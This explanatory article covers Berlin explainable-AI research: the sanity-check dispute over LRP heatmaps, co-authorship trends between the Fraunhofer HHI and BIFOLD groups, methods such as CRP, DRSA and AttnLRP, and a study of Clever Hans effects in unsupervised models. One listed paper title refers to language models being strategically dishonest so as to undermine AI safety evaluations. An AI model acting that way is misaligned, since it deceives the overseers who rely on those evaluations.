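An explanation of a network's decision should change if the network changes. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, beginning at the output, and checking whether the heatmaps changed too. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf of the Freie Universität Berlin, applied the test to LRP and seven other methods that send modified scores backward through a network. They presented the paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020. DeepLIFT was the only method that passed in every form they tested, and most versions of LRP failed.

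Their mathematical argument concerns rules that pass on only positive contributions. Under these rules, each layer mixes the relevance it receives from above, which gradually erases the differences. In the lower layer of the worked example, the first input gets two thirds of the relevance if it all arrives at the first hidden unit, and one third if it all arrives at the second. The first input's share must therefore lie between 33 and 67 percent, whatever the layers above do. With two such layers, the range shrinks to between 44 and 56 percent, and with five it is less than half a percentage point wide. In a deep network, the last layers can then change little more than the overall strength of the heatmap, even though they determine the predicted class.

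The experiments matched the theory. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues also sent pairs of random relevance scores backward through three networks and measured how similar they became. For most methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99 out of 1. Deep Taylor decomposition, which was meant to justify LRP theoretically, has the same defect because it uses the positive-only rule for most layers.

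The basic rule from the start of this section is exempt. It lets negative contributions through, and in common networks it equals the gradient times the input. But its heatmaps tend to be noisy, which is one reason practitioners prefer other versions. The Berlin researchers had already recommended applying the basic rule in the last layers and another rule in earlier layers. According to Sixt and colleagues, this helped only partly. On one network, the last layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap but not bring out different details, and on a deeper network the problem remained.

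*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) is a reply to tests of this kind. Leander Weber, Lapuschkin and Samek were at HHI, Müller and Samek listed TU Berlin and BIFOLD as affiliations, and Montavon was then at the Freie Universität, like the critics. BIFOLD grants partly funded the three HHI researchers' work.

The reply begins with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Several LRP versions did badly when the researchers randomised the weights. They did better than gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why randomisation can mislead:

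- The usual measure of similarity between heatmaps rewards noise. Two random heatmaps have nothing in common, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradients are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not react to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make it relevant. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so that even the output stays similar after one layer is randomised.

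Random weights are also unlikely to reverse the lead of neurons that are already very active below the randomised layers. If two groups of neurons are equally large but one is ten times as active, the less active group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more, according to the paper's formula. A good heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure.

This is a convincing argument against ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change. In their preprint, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) still accept the test's principle that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation, but they want to use the test only to check whether it changes at all.

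The reply does not refute the central finding of Sixt and colleagues. Neither their proof about positive-only rules nor the experiment with random relevance scores depends on a similarity score for heatmaps, and the nearly identical heatmaps for the cat and the dog involved no randomised weights. The blurring test cannot settle the matter either, because guided backpropagation, which also largely ignores the last layers, did well on it too. Most pictures in the standard test collection show a single kind of object, so a heatmap can do well just by finding that object, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Binder and colleagues themselves call this type of test imperfect. It is based on the pixel-flipping test that the inventors of LRP had introduced.

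The choice of rule therefore matters more to users than the name LRP. A positive-only heatmap can still reveal a suspicious tag in a corner, but it is poor evidence for why a network chose one class over another. Researchers have continued to debate the cause. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps represent the information a model used rather than a score for each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as a typical problem of methods with modified backward rules, and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

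## How much do the groups still publish together, and who does what?

The HHI XAI group and the researchers around Müller and Montavon still publish together, but much less often than they did before 2024. Most of their recent methods come from one side or the other, not both. Both sides invent new methods and work on problems from industry and medicine, so they don't divide the work neatly into basic research and applications.

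### Counting the joint papers

The table shows how many of Samek's and Lapuschkin's journal papers Müller or Montavon co-wrote. Samek's numbers come from his publication list hosted by Fraunhofer HHI, which runs to August 2026. Lapuschkin's list there ends in 2023, so his last row covers only the papers he wrote with Samek.

| Author | Period | Journal papers | With Müller | With Montavon | With either |
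|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek | 2015–2019 | 30 | 23 | 8 | 23 |
| Samek | 2020–2023 | 52 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Samek | 2024–August 2026 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Lapuschkin | 2015–2019 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Lapuschkin | 2020–2023 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Lapuschkin | 2024–August 2026 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Müller co-wrote 77 percent of Samek's journal papers in the first period, 35 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third. The share first fell because Samek's total output more than doubled, while the two kept publishing about four and a half papers together each year. It fell again because they now publish only about one and a half joint papers a year. Montavon's joint papers with Samek rose slightly, from three in four years to four in less than three years.

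Even these figures probably overstate the current cooperation, because journals can take years to publish a paper. Of the six joint papers since 2024, two had already appeared as preprints in 2018 and 2021, according to Sebastian Lapuschkin's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. A third has a journal identifier from 2022. The newest joint project on Samek's list is a December 2024 preprint about explaining quantum machine learning, which Montavon, Samek and Wiegand wrote with the physicist Jens Eisert and two others.

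The groups have stopped publishing together at conferences, where new machine-learning research usually appears first. Samek's list has 69 conference and workshop entries since 2024, some of them versions of the same paper, and neither Müller nor Montavon is an author of any. Five of the 30 entries from 2020 to 2023 have at least one of the two as an author.

The count has several limits:

- It includes Samek's papers on other subjects, such as video compression and brain signals.
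- It misses joint work by younger researchers. Anders, formerly in Müller's group, co-wrote a 2025 conference paper with the HHI group, for example.
- It leaves out papers by other members of the HHI group. The group's own list as of April 2025, Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, has three journal papers from 2024 without Samek or Lapuschkin. Neither Müller nor Montavon is on those.
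- Authorship doesn't show how much each person contributed.

### Two methods for finding concepts

In 2022, researchers on the BIFOLD side and at HHI each published new explanation methods for the same problem, even though BIFOLD presents its own work as basic research and HHI's as applied. Montavon's group at the Charité has added work in medicine.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not which features it used there. If the heatmap highlights a bird's head, the model may have used the head's colour, its shape or the eye.

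The HHI group's answer was Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Like LRP, CRP sends the output score backward through the network, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance pass through only one channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. In the earlier worked example, LRP gave the two inputs relevance scores of 5 and 4. The inputs get 4 and 2 if relevance passes only through the first hidden unit, and 1 and 2 if it passes only through the second, so the two partial explanations add up to the full one.

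To see what a channel represents, the researchers collect the images in which it contributed most to the output. The older practice was to collect the images that activated it most, but an active channel may have no influence on the decision. In one network, four channels responded to buttons. When the network recognised a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported that answer and the one for keyboard keys counted against it. These roles were nearly reversed when it recognised a laptop.

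CRP also showed why deleting a channel that has learned a shortcut can be risky. One channel that helped a network recognise safes, whistles and mops by the watermarks on the photographs also helped it recognise the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider's web.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people. They trained two image classifiers, one of which used a black border around the picture as a cue. Participants then judged from the explanations whether the border had influenced the result.

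| Explanation method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM (second best) | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients (worst) | 54% | 50% |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients, a common heatmap method, did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing but were the most confident. They rated CRP as the least clear method, even though it helped them most. Participants knew in advance which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people discover unknown ones.

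A single channel need not correspond to a single concept, as the HHI researchers acknowledged. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore look for new directions that combine many channels. They describe a layer by two lists of numbers. The list a contains the activations, and the list c contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. If the columns of a matrix U are the chosen directions, their joint relevance is:

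R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

In the worked example, both hidden units have the value 3, and their relevances are 6 and 3, so a is (3, 3) and c is (2, 1). The direction halfway between the two units has all the relevance, 9, and the direction at right angles to it has none, so the two units could represent a single concept.

The researchers developed two versions. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions that carry the most relevance on average. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) splits a layer into several groups of directions, each especially relevant in some images. For the class "basketball", DRSA separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

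Chormai and colleagues evaluated PRCA with a pixel-flipping test on whole image patches, where a lower score is better. On a standard image network with LRP, one PRCA direction scored 5.4, the single most relevant channel (the kind of unit CRP uses) scored 7.7, and a random direction scored 9.3. PRCA also did better than the single channel in the five other settings, although in one the difference was smaller than the largest error bar. The results suggest that combined directions capture a network's strategy better than single channels do. The test didn't cover CRP's example images or how useful either method is to people.

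The affiliations contradict the supposed roles. The CRP paper has seven authors, all of whom worked at HHI, and it lists TU Berlin and BIFOLD only because of Samek's and Wiegand's other posts. The DRSA paper, from the side that supposedly does basic research, has no author from HHI but does have one from industry. Chormai, Müller and Montavon all listed the TU Berlin machine learning group, and Jan Herrmann worked for the chemical company BASF.

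The groups still share tools when they publish separately. Chormai and colleagues computed some of their LRP explanations with Zennit, a software package that Anders, Samek, Müller, Lapuschkin and a fifth author describe in one of the joint journal papers.

### Two methods for transformers

The same thing happened with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Their central operation, attention, calculates how much weight each word should give to the others, then multiplies these weights by values that also come from the words.

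Such products are a problem for methods that should divide the output exactly among the inputs. If an input of 3 is multiplied by itself, the output is 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying gradient by input gives 18, twice the output. Treating one of the two factors as a constant makes the gradient 3 and the result 9, which equals the output.

Ali and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that existing explanation methods can badly violate this conservation of relevance in transformers. To remedy this, they treat part of the calculation, including the attention weights, as constant while computing the explanation. Ameen Ali was at Tel Aviv University, and his co-authors included Montavon and Müller but nobody from the HHI group.

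Two years later the HHI side published *AttnLRP* (2024), by Achtibat, Samek, Lapuschkin, Wiegand and three others. If the attention weights are fixed, an explanation can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, so AttnLRP adds rules for sending relevance through the weights as well. *AttnLRP* reported more faithful explanations than earlier methods produced, including the one by Ali and colleagues. The HHI group was improving on the BIFOLD side's theory, which is again basic research.

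### What each side has worked on since

HHI's most prominent recent method is *SemanticLens*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It uses a second AI model to map the parts of a network by meaning, so that a user can search the network for a concept such as "watermark". Its seven authors include Samek, Lapuschkin and Wiegand.

On the BIFOLD side, *RelP* (2025), by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Oliver Eberle and colleagues, uses the rules of LRP to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. Samek and Lapuschkin did not co-author it, although the topic is close to their current research.

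Much of the HHI group's work in 2026 is about language models. Samek's list includes *Circuit Insights*, *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* and *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. This is a shift from explaining single outputs to predicting and changing what a model does.

One side can continue a joint topic without the other, as happened with research on regression (predicting a number). In 2022 Samek, Müller and Montavon published an overview of explanations for regression models with Simon Letzgus and two others. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon then continued without Samek, and their paper on a method called XpertAI won the best paper award at a 2025 conference on explainable AI, according to BIFOLD's page *Dr. Simon Letzgus*. Letzgus and Müller have also done applied work, as HHI does, using explanations to check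 models of how much power wind turbines produce.

HHI has projects with a clear industrial purpose. In 2026, for example, Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote a paper on finding surface defects in semiconductor wafers. But medicine is at least as important in Samek's recent work. Judging by their titles, eight of his 26 journal papers since 2024 are about medicine or public health, with subjects including coronary arteries, tumours and digestive diseases. So the Charité group is not the only one in this circle that works on medical AI.

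### A joint study of models trained without labels

The most substantial recent joint paper on explainable AI follows up the 2019 study of Clever Hans effects. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that learn without labelled examples also give right answers for the wrong reasons. This flaw could do more damage in unsupervised models, because developers often build many applications on a single one. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

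The researchers first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They combined X-rays from a large American collection, all without COVID-19, with a smaller and more varied collection from GitHub. The detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients, was 88.6 percent. On the GitHub images alone, it fell to 75.2 percent, and the detector wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 healthy patients, or 40 percent. With so few patients, the exact rate is uncertain.

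To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It scores pairs of patches, one from each image. They found that PubMedCLIP had matched COVID-19 scans partly by the text printed on them.

They found related problems in general image models and in a system for detecting factory defects:

| Model | Hidden cue | Change in the test images | Result before | Result after |
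|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classifying trucks | Text and logos | A logo on every image | 85.0% accuracy | 80.5% accuracy |
| Barlow Twins, classifying fish | People holding the fish | Only images with people | 83.1% accuracy | 75.6% accuracy |
| D2Neighbors, detecting defects | Fine pixel noise | Smoother resizing | 4% of defects missed | 26% of defects missed |

In the last case, the defect detector got worse when the image quality improved. Smoother resizing removed the noise that had helped push defective products above the alarm threshold. A blur filter at the input largely solved the problem, raising the detector's overall score (F1) under the new conditions from 0.80 to 0.93. Removing the parts of CLIP that reacted most to text brought its accuracy on trucks with logos back to 85.0 percent.

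These tests support the explanations well, since the models got worse as the researchers would expect from the cues they had found. The broader claim that such effects are "widespread" in unsupervised learning has less support, because the study covers four models that learn image representations and a few defect detectors, but no text or sound.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the flaws more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions, so reading any text in a picture helps it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, which favours whatever is in the middle, often a person.

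All six authors listed TU Berlin, and five listed BIFOLD. Samek was the only one from HHI. Müller and Montavon were the corresponding authors, and two others also worked for the company Aignostics. Müller also gave an affiliation with Google DeepMind. The study was therefore mainly a TU Berlin project, like the original LRP paper, but it draws on earlier work by both groups. For the defect detector, the researchers used "virtual layers", which translate an image into frequencies and back without changing the model's output. Montavon had developed a version of this technique with Samek, Lapuschkin and Johanna Vielhaben.

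### Money and credit

BIFOLD still funds some work with HHI researchers. From April 2024 to March 2027, it is funding FakeXplain, a project on explanations for AI systems that help people detect disinformation. The project, described on researcher Vera Schmitt's page *BIFOLD Project*, compares several kinds of explanation and examines whether users understand them and find them meaningful. The page lists Samek as a partner under his HHI affiliation, alongside Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin and a professor from Tel Aviv University. It is unclear whether HHI receives any of the money.

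When Eisert became a fellow, BIFOLD (2025) noted that fellows can regularly apply for money for such joint projects. Eisert is a professor at the Freie Universität and is affiliated with HHI. BIFOLD mentioned his work with Samek as one of the existing links.

The institutions also credit each other generously, which makes their cooperation look closer than it does from the author lists. When CRP appeared in a journal, Fraunhofer HHI (2023) announced it as a method from "Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin and BIFOLD" and as a result of many years of collaboration between scientists at HHI and BIFOLD. That description fits LRP, on which CRP is based, but everyone who wrote the CRP paper worked at HHI.

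BIFOLD, in turn, published *Fraunhofer HHI wins prestigious Best Paper Award for XAI research*, which described a prize from the journal *Information Fusion* as a sign of Berlin's growing role in the field and named both institutions as contributors to that role. The winning paper was an international manifesto on open problems in explainable AI. BIFOLD said 27 researchers were behind it, but Samek's publication list names 19 authors, of whom only Samek is from the Berlin circle.
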